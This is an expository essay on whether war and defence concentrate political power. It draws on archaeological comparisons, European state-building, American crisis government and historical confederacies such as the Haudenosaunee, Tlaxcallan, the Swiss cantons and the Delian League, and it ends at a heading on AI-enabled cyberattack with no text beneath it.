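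Peregrine and Ember expected frequent war with outsiders to favour exclusive leaders, because people in a crisis want quick decisions. They found no reliable sign of this. In a test on nine societies that also allowed for natural disasters, war had a p-value of 0.722, meaning that if war had no effect, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 72% of the time. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

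The reverse prediction did better. In a model of ten societies, exclusive leadership predicted more external war (p = 0.009). Peregrine and Ember suggest a loop in which crises bring exclusive leaders to power, and these leaders then start wars to secure the outside resources their position depends on. But they call the study preliminary, and a model with three predictors can easily fit so few societies closely by chance.

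Their raw scores are more useful than the tests. The Masai of East Africa, the Riffians of Morocco and the Abkhaz of the Caucasus had the same score for external war as the Koreans and the Vietnamese. But the first three scored between 7 and 9 on exclusive leadership, while the Koreans and Vietnamese each scored 17. Frequent war evidently occurred under both shared and exclusive leadership. The two peoples with hardly any external war, the Sámi of northern Europe and the Siriono of Bolivia, both had shared leadership. This is consistent with war being necessary for exclusive rule, but two cases are very weak evidence.

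The same volume describes a region where sharing power may have been the better defence. Several centuries ago, people in the northern Tequila valleys of western Mexico faced two hostile neighbours, the Tarascans and the Caxcanes. They formed small polities that could raise fighters together but were not dominated by any one person or family, and they stayed independent. The Tarascans easily conquered nearby polities where power was more concentrated. Verenice Heredia Espinoza, who studied the valleys, infers the form of government mainly from the layout of settlements, the kind of reasoning that proved risky with the Wari ruins.

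### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they examine different outcomes. Turchin and colleagues explain scale and hierarchy, McCoy and colleagues describe inequality, and Feinman and colleagues measure concentration of power and exclusion from government. Feinman and Peregrine also co-wrote the 2022 Seshat study.

A hypothetical state could fit all three. Suppose Marrow, a farming state of 36,000 people, acquires cavalry and iron and grows to a million people over several centuries, as the Seshat equation predicts. If an assembly taxes every household to pay for the horses, Marrow may remain about as collective as it was. If its commanders capture a silver mine and pay the cavalry from that, they no longer need the assembly. In either case, its houses may grow more unequal if good land is scarce and a few families own most of it.

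The example also suggests that wars of conquest could concentrate power in a way that defence doesn't. A conqueror can win mines, estates and slaves, all of which are external revenue. Feinman and colleagues include war booty in their definition, though they don't mention it in any of their four questions. Successful defenders usually capture nothing, so the people they protect have to pay for the defence unless their ruler already has an independent income. None of these studies tested whether conquest and defence differ in this way, which would require data on who attacked whom and who paid.

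Researchers disagree about whether long chains of command put more power in the hands of those at the top. Many assume they do, and Turchin and colleagues used hierarchy as a proxy for concentrated power when they tested whether it causes growth. In Feinman's sample, however, levels of hierarchy account for only about a sixth of the variation in autocracy. If that holds in larger samples, evidence that war adds levels of command is weak evidence that it removes the checks on whoever is in command.

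The Seshat data are also recorded at hundred-year intervals, so they can miss shorter periods of unchecked rule. Suppose a city gives one general full control in 320 BC, he refuses to step down, and the citizens recover their council in 285 BC. The entry for 300 BC would include his rule, but if the same events fell between 290 and 255 BC, the entries for 300 and 200 BC would both miss them. That omission matters because thirty-five years is most of an adult life. Researchers need written histories to find out how such rulers gained and lost control.

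## War and the growth of states in written history

Tax accounts, treaties and laws record details that ruins do not, such as how much a ruler collected, whose permission he needed, and when a wartime power was supposed to end. Researchers can use them to test Tilly's argument that European rulers built states to pay for their wars. Tests using the taxes that states raised have produced rather different results from tests using the land they held.

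### When money began to win battles

War alone can't have produced strong states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015) point out in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* that medieval Europe and pre-colonial Bali had plenty of war, but neither developed a capable central government. In their view, the difference in Europe after 1500 was a change in the cost of fighting.

A simplified version of their model shows why the price of war matters. Suppose one ruler collects 3 tons of silver a year and his neighbour collects 1, and the winner of a war takes both revenues. If money makes no difference on the battlefield, each wins half the time and can expect 2 tons from a war. That is twice what the poorer ruler has and a third less than the richer one has, so the poorer ruler attacks. Neither has much reason to build a tax office, since he would lose its receipts half the time. Now suppose that each side's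 chance of winning is proportional to the square of its revenue. The richer ruler wins nine times out of ten and can expect 3.6 tons, which leaves his neighbour 0.4. Rulers now have more reason to raise revenue, because it helps them win. A ruler whose country is already cohesive can do so at modest cost, but one who would first have to buy off or fight a dozen local princes may decide not to compete.

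Gennaioli and Voth tested whether money did come to matter more by comparing the tax revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650 it won more often than its opponent, and up to three times as often when its advantage was large. Having more people than the enemy made no consistent difference. The change around 1650 is less certain than these results suggest, because the regressions use 257 of the battles, and only 38 of those are from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 after, with margins of error so wide that the two could easily be equal.

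Taxes diverged much more clearly. In 1500 the English government took the equivalent of 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages per head each year, and by 1780 it took 15.5. In the Ottoman Empire the figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780, shortly before its neighbours finished partitioning the country.

Gennaioli and Voth then sorted states by how divided they were, using their size, ethnic diversity and the number of separate states on the same territory in 1300. They looked for cases where the tax burden fell from one fifty-year period to the next. Among cohesive states, it never fell before 1650 and fell an eighth of the time afterwards. Among divided states, the share of falls rose from an eighth to a third. These fractions must rest on very few cases, since the related regressions contain 53 observations, 19 of them for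 divided states. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not identifying causes.

They also estimate that, within the same country, each extra point on an index of constraints on the ruler went with about 1.2 more days' wages in tax per head, compared with an average of 7.4. A possible reason, from their model, is that these constraints reduce domestic opposition to central taxation. If so, a state can centralize its finances while its ruler becomes less free to act alone. War doesn't reliably lead to this, however. Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, note that war was very common in both China and Europe, but representative government flourished only in Europe.

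### Castles and artillery fortresses

Castles illustrate how far the cost of a defence can shape its politics. In 1125 the Laurenburg family built a castle at Nassau, in western Germany. By 1160 they were levying taxes and tolls and holding courts as counts of Nassau, and by the early fourteenth century their heirs had split the county into at least four states. Inheritance divided the county, but castles made it practical for a small lord to keep what he claimed. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson, 2016) quotes a history saying that along the Rhine "even the Lord of a single tower was often almost an ..."

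Private castles therefore spread power among lords and kept it from kings. They did not spread power to the villagers, who lived much as the people of Tarn do, under one man who held the only stronghold in the valley.

After about 1400, cannon could bring down in hours walls that had withstood sieges of a year. Italian engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a fortress of massive earth bulwarks faced with brick, which could absorb cannon fire. In the 1670s the soldier Roger Boyle reckoned there were twenty sieges for every battle. The new fortresses were so expensive that Louis XIV supposedly asked whether the walls of Besançon were made of gold. In Tilly's view, their cost favoured states with more taxpayers.

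The difference in cost between castles and artillery fortresses can explain why their political effects differed. The offence-defence balance can't, because both made attack harder. Suppose a castle costs 500 pounds and an artillery fortress 50,000. A baron who can set aside 50 pounds a year could pay for the castle in ten years, but the fortress would take him a thousand. Only someone who can tax a large number of people, or borrow against future taxes, can afford the fortress.

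Expensive defence favoured wealthy states, but not necessarily kingdoms, because for a long time much of Europe's wealth was in small states. Abramson points out that the Della Scala lords of northern Italy had twice England's tax income in the fourteenth century, and that Venice's revenue in the fifteenth was 60% greater than France's. City-states also learned to borrow earlier than kingdoms did, and anyone with cash could hire a mercenary captain and his men for a season.

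Historians call the upheaval in warfare the "military revolution" and disagree about when it occurred. Michael Roberts, who proposed the idea, emphasised new infantry drill under Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus. Geoffrey Parker and William McNeill emphasised the earlier development of siege guns and of fortresses built to withstand them. Jeremy Black prefers the years from 1660 to 1710, when the flintlock musket spread, while Clifford Rogers sees a nearly continuous series of changes from the start of the Hundred Years War in the fourteenth century. This disagreement makes the theory harder to refute, because with more than three centuries of candidate dates, someone looking for a break in the data has a good chance of finding one near the arrival of some new weapon.

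### Why small states lasted

Abramson avoided the problem by looking at the whole period from 1100 to 1790. He mapped every European state, which he defined as any territory that had its own executive, could collect taxes and was not under foreign occupation. If guns and fortresses favoured large states, the typical state should have grown, but the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to 290 in 1790. The average grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790 because of a few very large states.

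Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. Abramson found no period in which this pattern differed significantly from its average, so the finding does not depend on when one dates the military revolution.

He attributes the small states to towns, whose merchants could pay to defend their independence. Independence might also have helped towns grow, so he estimated the effect of towns using slow changes in how well the climate suited wheat. These changes affected how many townspeople a region could feed but had no obvious direct effect on its borders. He estimates that doubling the urban population of a 100-by-100-kilometre square increased the number of states in it by between 0.4 and 0.9.

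Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched Abramson's own maps with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the chance of two randomly chosen places in Europe belonging to the same state rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

Both results can be true of the same map. Imagine a continent divided equally among ten states. The median state holds 10% of the land, and two random places share a government with probability 0.10. If one state then conquers enough land to hold 91%, leaving the other nine with 1% each, the median falls to 1% and the probability rises to 0.83. Someone counting states would conclude that small ones had prevailed, even though most people would live in the largest one.

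Cederman and colleagues also found that small states disappeared more often than large ones in wartime, while large states disappeared more often in peacetime. Many states ended through dynastic unions rather than war, which may be why Abramson found no advantage in size. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by fighting, and much of the early Habsburg expansion came through marriage. States that had already won land in war tended to win more, though in one of the stricter tests, which compared each state only with itself, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

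Their evidence supports Tilly on territory. But it is about conquest, and the states that started wars generally took the land. The evidence also doesn't suggest that war always enlarges states. The measure of concentration stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century, fell when the multiethnic empires collapsed at the end of the First World War, and was down to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

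### The garrison state

In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that the world might be moving towards "garrison states", in which specialists in violence would be the most powerful group. He reasoned that bombers had put every civilian within range of the enemy, and that people who were always in danger might accept permanent discipline. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, which can reach any hospital or water company with an internet connection.

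According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State*, opponents of American intervention abroad warned that fighting in Europe and Asia would militarise the country. Supporters replied that staying out would militarise it, because the United States would have to stay armed permanently if it faced a hostile continent alone.

The Cold War was a fair test because the danger lasted more than forty years. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, Friedberg (2000) examined how the United States raised money and soldiers and how it directed arms production, military research and the industries supporting them. In all five, the policies Washington adopted between 1945 and about 1961 required a weaker and less intrusive central state than the serious alternatives would have.

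Friedberg gives two main reasons why they lost. Power was divided between president and Congress, which made it harder to build new central institutions. Americans also distrusted a strong state, including some of the highest officials, who in most countries are the keenest to build one. He acknowledges that not all the motives were noble, since many southern Democrats who wanted a weak government in Washington were also racists. He also thinks the most determined opponents of state power would have left the country dangerously weak.

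Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, had suggested a simpler explanation, that nuclear weapons let a weak government field a formidable force cheaply. Friedberg answers that influential people proposed other ways of preparing for nuclear war, some needing far more effort from society, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and built a very different state. The Soviet comparison shows that the technology didn't dictate the outcome. But the two countries had differed greatly before either had a bomb, so the comparison leaves open how much the technology contributed.

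Others deny that the United States avoided becoming a garrison state. Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron*, a history of the national security state, and describes it as common wisdom among academics that a garrison state did emerge. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the American state with. Friedberg accepts that it was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but he compares it with what it might have become. The president also acquired sole authority to order a nuclear strike, a change that hardly appears in a study of taxes, soldiers and factories. This extreme concentration of power required neither a large bureaucracy nor an obedient population.

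### What remains after the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a *ratchet*. Its powers expand suddenly in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but they remain larger than they would have been without the crisis. People in a crisis want quick action and tolerate less debate, so officials have more freedom to follow their own preferences. When the crisis ends, some of the new agencies and legal precedents remain, and the public has become used to them.

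Higgs cared more about how much a government can command than about how much it spends. Commands also hide costs from taxpayers. If an army needs 100,000 soldiers and would have to pay them 30,000 dollars each to volunteer, the bill is 3 billion dollars and taxpayers will notice. If the government conscripts them at 10,000 dollars each, the budget shows 1 billion, and the conscripts bear the other 2 billion.

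The Second World War is the natural place to look for a ratchet. The official table *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt* gives the US figures as percentages of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The last column here is total spending minus defence.

| Year | Federal revenue | Total spending | Defence | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
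| 1940 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 1944 | 20.9 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 5.8 |
| 1948 | 16.2 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 1953 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| 1978 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 |
| 2000 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 15.4 |

The ratchet is clear in revenue, which more than doubled and never fell back close to its old level. It is less clear in spending, which by 1948 was less than two percentage points above its 1940 level, and defence accounted for all of the difference. Civilian spending took up the same share of the economy as before the war, and its large increase came decades later.

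This timing fits an account in which war built the tax system and voters later used it for other purposes. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) discusses earlier research with a similar account, which holds that the Depression had made voters want more redistribution, that Congress partly held them back, and that wartime taxes made it affordable. The paper's own tests found that defence cuts led to lasting increases in payments to households when the economy had recently been growing well. A ratchet that depends on growth and pays for pensions does not look like officials clinging to emergency powers.

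The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, raises a broader objection. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. Even the Independent Institute, a think tank long associated with Higgs, concedes that federal growth can look moderate by some measures. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, while the American population more than doubled.

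These objections weaken the ratchet most as an explanation of large budgets. Higgs could reply that they miss his point about authority, and conscription supports him. Congress introduced the country's first peacetime draft in 1940, let it lapse in 1947, restored it in 1948, and kept it until 1973. But the draft did end, so this expansion of authority was reversible.

### Consent, command and expiry

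Arming heavily did not by itself decide who held power. In 1780 England had 188,000 men under arms and Prussia had 181,000, and both had raised taxes steeply to pay for them. In England, Parliament voted the taxes, and from 1689 it usually authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time. A king who stopped summoning Parliament would soon have been unable to pay his army or lawfully discipline it.

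Prussia's rulers escaped this kind of dependence. In 1653 the estates of Brandenburg, an assembly dominated by nobles, granted their prince money for an army for six years. War broke out before the grant expired, and he went on to collect taxes without their consent, using soldiers where necessary. After Prussia seized Silesia in 1740, it suppressed the estates there too, put salaried officials in charge of the taxes and more than doubled the yield. Frederick the Great then covered between a third and a half of the cost of the Seven Years War with external revenue, taken from occupied territories whose people had no say.

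Geography may deserve some of the credit that Parliament usually gets. Prussia had no navy, whereas 109,000 of the 188,000 men in England's armed forces were sailors, and a navy is of little use for collecting taxes inland.

Requiring consent can also leave a state helpless if too many people are able to refuse. Reforms in Poland failed because the assembly of nobles had to approve them unanimously. The Swabian League, an alliance of German towns, lost the battle of Döffingen in 1388 despite having more men, partly because some forty commissioners had to approve its manoeuvres. England avoided both problems because a majority in Parliament could grant the money, and commanders could then fight without needing Parliament to approve their tactics.

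Control over money restrains a government only when it needs a lot of money. A president's authority to launch nuclear weapons never depended on raising a large army, and an order cutting a company off the internet would cost the government almost nothing. The annual vote on taxes offers little protection against powers that need so little money. It matters more who else must agree to their use and whether they expire. Even then, an expiry date may not end a power. American draft laws came up for renewal every few years, but from 1948 until the last years of the Vietnam War, opponents of conscription never had the votes to end it.

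## Decentralized defences that worked, and how some ended

England's Parliament restrained kings who already commanded armies. Other societies held off dangerous enemies without such a ruler, some for centuries. Several of these shared defences later collapsed, and one, the Delian League, became an empire.

### Two Iroquoian confederacies

In the seventeenth century the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) lived in what is now New York State, and the Wendat (Huron) lived near Lake Huron in Ontario. Each was a confederacy of farming peoples with about 20,000 to 30,000 members. In *Premodern Confederacies*, Birch (2022) compares them with leagues from Ireland to Korea.

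The Haudenosaunee confederacy began in the late 1400s or the 1500s as a peace among five warring nations. It required ceremonies and reparations after a killing, to keep one death from starting a war. Its founders created 50 chiefly titles and divided them among the clans. The same clans existed in several nations, so a council member usually had kin on the other side of a quarrel. The senior women of each clan chose the men who held its titles and could remove them.

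The council needed everyone's agreement and had no army or treasury. Local leaders ran the wars. *Chiefdom Confederacies and State Origins* (Gibson, 2011) describes them as village headmen who had risen by merit. Each community supplied its own fighters, who went for prestige, revenge or captives. Nobody could order a man to go, so there was little formal punishment for shirking. The confederacy helped defence mainly by freeing its members from having to guard against each other. In Spolaore's model, a promise of peace between two neighbours cuts their spending on arms by more than half.

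The peace did not extend to outsiders, and Haudenosaunee raids drove other peoples north, where many joined the Wendat. The Wendat council consisted mostly of headmen who already sat on the councils of the four Wendat nations, and it dealt mainly with attack and defence against the Haudenosaunee. Villages governed themselves. By 1651 the Haudenosaunee had scattered the whole Wendat confederacy. Epidemics had already killed about half the Wendat, and the attackers had more guns. The defeat is little evidence against confederacies, because the victors were also a confederacy.

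The Haudenosaunee council lasted until January 1777, when its nations could not agree on whether to stay neutral in the American Revolution or fight for Britain. They "covered" the council fire, which suspended the confederacy and left each nation free to choose. Some then fought on opposite sides, and in 1779 an American army burned about forty of their towns. The rule that protected each nation from being outvoted also left them without a common policy during the war. The nations later re-established the confederacy, which still exists.

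### A council surrounded by an empire

Tlaxcallan, a state in the highlands east of present-day Mexico City, had a much stronger government than either confederacy, but no king. The Aztec empire had encircled it by 1519. Fargher, Blanton and Heredia Espinoza put its area at 1,400 square kilometres in *Egalitarian Ideology and Political Power in Prehispanic Central Mexico* (2010). Their later article, *Collective Action, Good Government, and Democracy in Tlaxcallan, Mexico* (2022), gives an area of about 2,500 square kilometres and a population of 250,000 to 300,000.

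A council of between 50 and 200 members decided on war and peace, appointed officials and served as the highest court. Members debated until they agreed. A commoner could earn a seat, usually by distinguished service in war. Each member ran a district whose revenue paid his salary and supported the state, but the land remained state property and others watched the accounts closely. According to a colonial chronicler, a member who grew too rich faced execution and the loss of his property, though it is unclear whether the council or a crowd carried this out. Fargher and colleagues estimate that about one household in seven (4,000 of some 28,500) supplied officials of some kind.

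This arrangement suited the way people fought. Carballo (2022) explains in *Governance Strategies in Precolonial Central Mexico* that armies in the region used stone weapons available to everyone and had no cavalry, so the side that fielded more men usually won. A state that let commoners gain status by fighting gave them a reason to join the army. Tlaxcallan also took in Otomí refugees from Aztec rule and made their leaders eligible for the council. According to the chronicler, Otomí leaders refused when the Aztecs tried to bribe them to change sides.

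*The Aztec "Flowery War"* (Isaac, 1983) argues that the Aztecs had strong reasons to conquer the wider valley around Tlaxcallan, tried hard and failed. Some writers have doubted that they wanted to conquer Tlaxcallan, and UC San Diego's *Excursus on Tlaxcállan* (2022) mentions the emperor Moctezuma's boast that he could easily do so if it became a nuisance. Isaac's reading is more convincing, since a ruler whose armies have failed has good reason to say they weren't trying. The description of Tlaxcallan's government comes largely from Spaniards and colonial writers, who had their own biases. But Carballo notes that the conquistadors generally looked for a single ruler to negotiate with, so their report that Tlaxcallan had none deserves some trust.

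Alliances were less reliable than the council. Tlaxcallan's pact with the neighbouring cities of Cholula and Huejotzingo broke down, probably because pro-Aztec nobles in Cholula worked against it. In September 1519, Tlaxcallan's forces fought the Spanish invader Hernán Cortés (Oxford University Press, 2021). The council then allied with him against the Aztecs, and convicted one of its leading generals of treason for attacking the Spaniards anyway. The alliance brought down the Aztec empire in 1521 but left Tlaxcallan under Spanish rule.

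Tlaxcallan centralized its revenue and courts without concentrating power. It relied on taxes from its own people rather than external revenue, as one would expect from the global comparisons.

### The Swiss cantons

The Old Swiss Confederacy dates from 1291, when three Alpine communities under Habsburg lords agreed to keep the peace and defend one another. By 1513 it had thirteen members, called cantons, and several hundred thousand people. Some cantons were rural democracies, while guilds or a few old families ran others. Each canton sent delegates to a common assembly, the Diet, where it had one vote whatever its size.

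The Swiss cantons raised and paid their own infantry. In 1386 they beat a Habsburg army at Sempach and killed the duke who led it. A few years later they agreed on common rules for conduct in battle, including when soldiers could start looting, and left each canton to punish its own offenders. Trade helped hold them together, because people in the mountains needed grain from outside and people on the plains needed cattle and milk from the mountains.

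The Diet struggled to enforce its decisions. It forbade men to enlist in foreign armies without permission, but both the men and the foreign rulers usually ignored the ban. The cantons also fought several wars among themselves, and Birch notes that outside mediators, often French, helped to prevent a break-up. The confederacy therefore lasted five centuries partly because a powerful neighbour preferred it to stay united.

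France ended it in 1798. Birch fairly attributes this to the invasion rather than to internal discord, but discord made the invasion easier. The cantons had renewed their oath of mutual help that January, yet when the French marched on Bern in March, the others sent few men, and most of those withdrew without fighting. Several cantons also ruled subjects who had little reason to defend them. Bern had ruled French-speaking Vaud for more than 250 years without giving its people a vote, and many of them welcomed the invaders.

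### Dikes and inspectors

Dutch farmers built their defences against the sea and the rivers through local bodies called *waterschappen*, or water boards. One of them, Rijnland, appears in a charter of 1255 and still operates. A dike is the standard example of weakest-link defence, so the boards had to make sure that nobody's stretch was too low.

They solved this by giving each landholder a marked section of dike to maintain, in proportion to his land. Landholders commonly chose the board members. On fixed days each year the board walked the dike with its chairman, the dike reeve. If a section was in poor repair, the owner paid a fine, or the board had the work done and charged him at least double the cost. A farmer who couldn't maintain his section could stick his spade in the dike and leave. Whoever pulled it out got the land and the duty that went with it. During a flood the reeve could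 order everyone to the dike, but this power lapsed when the water went down.

The boards weren't fully independent. In much of Holland the count appointed the reeve, and a board's power to fine people rested partly on the count's charter. Votes usually depended on holding land, so labourers had no say, even though floods threatened their lives too. Over the centuries most boards replaced dike duty with a tax and hired contractors. Fewer people then controlled the money and did the work, but the reeves did not become lords, because the landholders who paid the tax still chose the board and the board had no soldiers.

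Local control also failed at times. In 1421 a storm broke the dikes of the Grote Waard, a large reclaimed area near Dordrecht, after years of civil war and quarrels over upkeep. Much of it stayed under water for centuries. In 1953 a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the south-west Netherlands, where many small boards had dikes that were too low. The national government then took over the largest works and closed off most of the estuaries. Mergers reduced the number of boards from about 2,600 to 21. The Dutch centralized much of their flood defence because the old boards had proved too small, but voters still elect most board members.

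### Flight to the hills

People can also protect themselves by leaving, as Carneiro's defeated villagers did in the Amazon. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that people settled much of highland Southeast Asia this way, in a region he called Zomia that runs from central Vietnam to north-eastern India. Lowland kingdoms needed people to grow rice, pay taxes and fight, and in his account many of them escaped into the mountains over some two thousand years.

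They then lived in ways that made them hard to rule. They moved their fields every few years and grew roots such as cassava, which a farmer can leave in the ground until he needs them and a tax collector can't easily find. They lived in small, scattered groups without permanent chiefs, so a conqueror had nobody to negotiate with or replace. Each household decided for itself whether to flee, and gave up land and comfort if it did. A family that stayed behind got no protection from its neighbours' flight, so free-riding was not a problem. The family may even have been worse off, since the king now had fewer people to tax.

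The historian Victor Lieberman objected in 2010 that Scott had too little evidence from Burmese sources for large movements into the hills, and that the highlanders' way of life might be an adaptation to their surroundings. Shifting cultivation suits steep, wooded land with few people on it, and people in the interior of Borneo lived in much the same way though they had no comparable lowland kingdom to flee. The objection is serious because Scott often infers a motive from a result. Cassava, for example, is hard to tax whether or not anyone planted it for that reason. But the objection does not undermine the more modest claim that states found such people very difficult to govern.

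Scott himself thought his account stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. Before then, fleeing there had worked because the distance was hard for governments to cross.

### How the Delian League became an empire

The Delian League began in 478 BC, after the Greeks had repelled two Persian invasions. Cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead them against Persia because they hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias. *From League to Empire* (2016) argues that the first members joined willingly and that everyone took their independence for granted.

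Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation), describes how Athens decided which allies would provide warships and which would pay money. Lesbos, Chios and Samos certainly sent ships at first, and many other allies probably did too, according to Blackman's *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*. The money went to a treasury on the sacred island of Delos, but Athenian officials collected it.

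When Naxos tried to leave a few years later, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls this the first time Athens subjugated an ally contrary to the agreement. More allies revolted later, mostly because Athens strictly enforced their duties to pay tribute, supply ships and serve.

Many of Athens's allies disliked long campaigns away from home and arranged to pay money instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. When an ally later rebelled, it had no navy and no practice in war, and Thucydides thought the allies had only themselves to blame.

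Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Athens has 100 warships and ten allies have 10 each. If one ally rebels and the other nine support it, each side has 100 ships. Now suppose that all ten allies instead pay Athens to build and crew their ships. The alliance still has 200 ships to use against Persia, but Athens controls all of them, and an ally that rebels has none, even if the other nine support it.

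The allies lost their remaining fleets one at a time. Thasos revolted in 465 BC over its mines and trading posts and held out for more than two years. Athens then made it pull down its walls, hand over its ships and pay tribute. In 454 the treasury moved to Athens. Samos lost its fleet and walls after a revolt in 440, and by 431 only Chios and Lesbos still supplied ships.

Athenian citizens could dismiss and prosecute their leaders throughout this period, so no Athenian gained unchecked power. But the allies came under the power of Athens as a whole, which they could not check. The tribute was external revenue for Athens, since Athenians voted on how to spend it while the allies paid most of it. Carballo compares Athens with the Aztec empire, which grew out of an alliance of three cities and also came to be dominated by one member.

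Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet and ended the empire in 404 BC. When Athens recruited a second league in the 370s, it had to promise in writing that it would impose no tribute, garrisons or governors, and the allies got their own council, in which Athens had no vote. Several of the strongest members left in the 350s, and Athens failed to stop them by going to war. The safeguards and the fleets those members still had protected them from Athens but also made the league easier to break up.

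### Division, and the commander who stayed

The Muscogee (Creek) confederacy of Georgia and Alabama is the clearest case of a league that lost because its members would not act together. In the eighteenth century it united about 60 self-governing towns against European encroachment. Town chiefs met in a National Council, which had no fixed meeting place and decided by consensus. War leaders answered to the council, and the towns supplied the fighters.

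In 1813 the confederacy's members went to war with each other. One faction, the Red Sticks, wanted to resist American settlement and influence by force, while many other towns preferred to accommodate the United States. The American general Andrew Jackson and his Muscogee and Cherokee allies attacked the Red Sticks, killing about 800 of them at Horseshoe Bend in March 1814. In the treaty that followed, the United States took more than 20 million acres, including land that belonged to towns on Jackson's side. A united confederacy might still have lost to such a large opponent, but it would probably not have supplied part of the army that defeated it.

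Other leagues turned into kingdoms. In Koguryŏ, north of the Yalu river, five clans formed a league to defend themselves against the expanding Chinese empire. The clan chiefs governed together and elected one of themselves as supreme commander. In the first century BC the post became hereditary, and the confederacy became a kingdom. This closely matches Carneiro's revised theory, in which a temporary war leader never gives up his command. Birch's account is only a few lines long, so it is hard to know why the other chiefs let this happen.

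### The leagues that left no trace

The confederacies in Birch's review lasted about 250 years on average, from roughly a century for the Boeotian League in Greece to 500 years for the Swiss. Of the fourteen whose endings she describes most clearly, six fell mainly to outside enemies, four broke up from within, and in four a ruler or dynasty turned the league into a kingdom or state. She chose the cases to explore how confederacies work, not as a representative sample.

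Whitaker's *Why Do Confederations Survive Longer and Better than States* lists 55 confederations with an average life of 313 years, which it compares with 150 to 220 years for states. This is weak evidence, because Whitaker compiled the list to support a plan for remaking government along confederal lines, and it counts many kinds of survival, including revival after a conquest.

Both averages also leave out leagues that failed too early for anyone to record them. Suppose that out of 100 defensive leagues, 80 fall apart after five years and 20 last 250 years. The true average is 54 years, but a historian who knows only about the 20 would put it at 250. Nobody seems to have counted premodern leagues with the early failures included. States are better documented. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that, in a study of hundreds of states,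 the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries.

The political scientists Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2018 that governments had kept about half of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 2003, and 41% of those in defence pacts. The defence pact figure probably understates how well such pacts work, because attackers are more likely to choose victims whose allies look unreliable, and a pact that deters every attacker never enters the data. Even so, these figures help correct the impression left by a list of famous survivors.

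History also has many decentralized defenders who lost. ACOUP's *How to Raise a Tribal Army in Pre-Roman Europe, Part III* (2024) describes how Gauls and Celtiberians, both of whom Rome conquered, could organise armies together although none of their governments had a monopoly of force.

### What the lasting defences had in common

In most of the long-lived cases, members kept their own forces. The Delian League is strong evidence that this matters, since the allies that still had fleets kept their privileges longest. But separate forces only protect members from a dominant partner and don't stop them from splitting. Every Muscogee town had its own warriors, and some towns used theirs against other towns. Members can also sometimes pay money instead of serving without losing their freedom. Dutch farmers in the water boards did this, as the Aegean cities had, but the farmers' money went to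 dikes, while the cities' money went to a navy that could be used against them.

It also helps if members can see what the others contribute. *Collective action, premodern good government* (2024), which draws on a comparison of 30 premodern states, says people are willing to do their part as long as they believe others are doing theirs. *Origins, Foundations, Sustainability and Trip Lines of Good Governance* (Feinman, Blanton and colleagues, 2022) stresses the value of plazas and council houses where participants could watch one another. Anyone could walk along a Dutch dike and see whose section was crumbling. The Delian League was also unusually transparent. From 454 BC Athens carved yearly records in stone, from which readers could work out what each city had paid. But these records helped Athens collect, because only Athens could punish a city that fell behind.

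So it matters who punishes shirkers. Dutch landholders answered to a board of other landholders, and Tlaxcallan's councillors tried their own colleagues. The Hanseatic League, an association of north European trading cities, could shut a member out of its trade, as it did to Cologne in 1471. Enforcement by equals works well for duties that recur every year, because a shirker will need the others again. It is much weaker in a sudden emergency. In March 1798 the French were defeating the only cantons that had a reason to punish those that stayed at home. The Haudenosaunee managed for more than two centuries with hardly any enforcement, but their members mostly had to refrain from something, which is easier than sending troops.

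Favourable terrain or technology is the least dependable of these conditions. The Alps helped the Swiss for centuries but did not save them in 1798. Samos was an island with strong walls, but Athens had the better fleet. According to Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League* (2025), the league won wars and then lost members when technology changed. In Tlaxcallan, technology mattered because everyone could have the same weapons, not because defence was easier than attack. The Spaniards' steel and horses ended that equality.

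These four conditions don't explain the Haudenosaunee and Muscogee failures, in which members disagreed about whom to fight. Both councils required consensus. Tlaxcallan's did too, but an enemy surrounded it, so its council had little to disagree about until Cortés offered an alternative. A human enemy can always offer some members a separate deal, as the Aztecs did with the Otomí. The water boards have lasted longer than any of the leagues, and one reason may be that their members, who defend against the sea, have no enemy to defect to.

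## Defence against AI-enabled cyberattack as it is now organised

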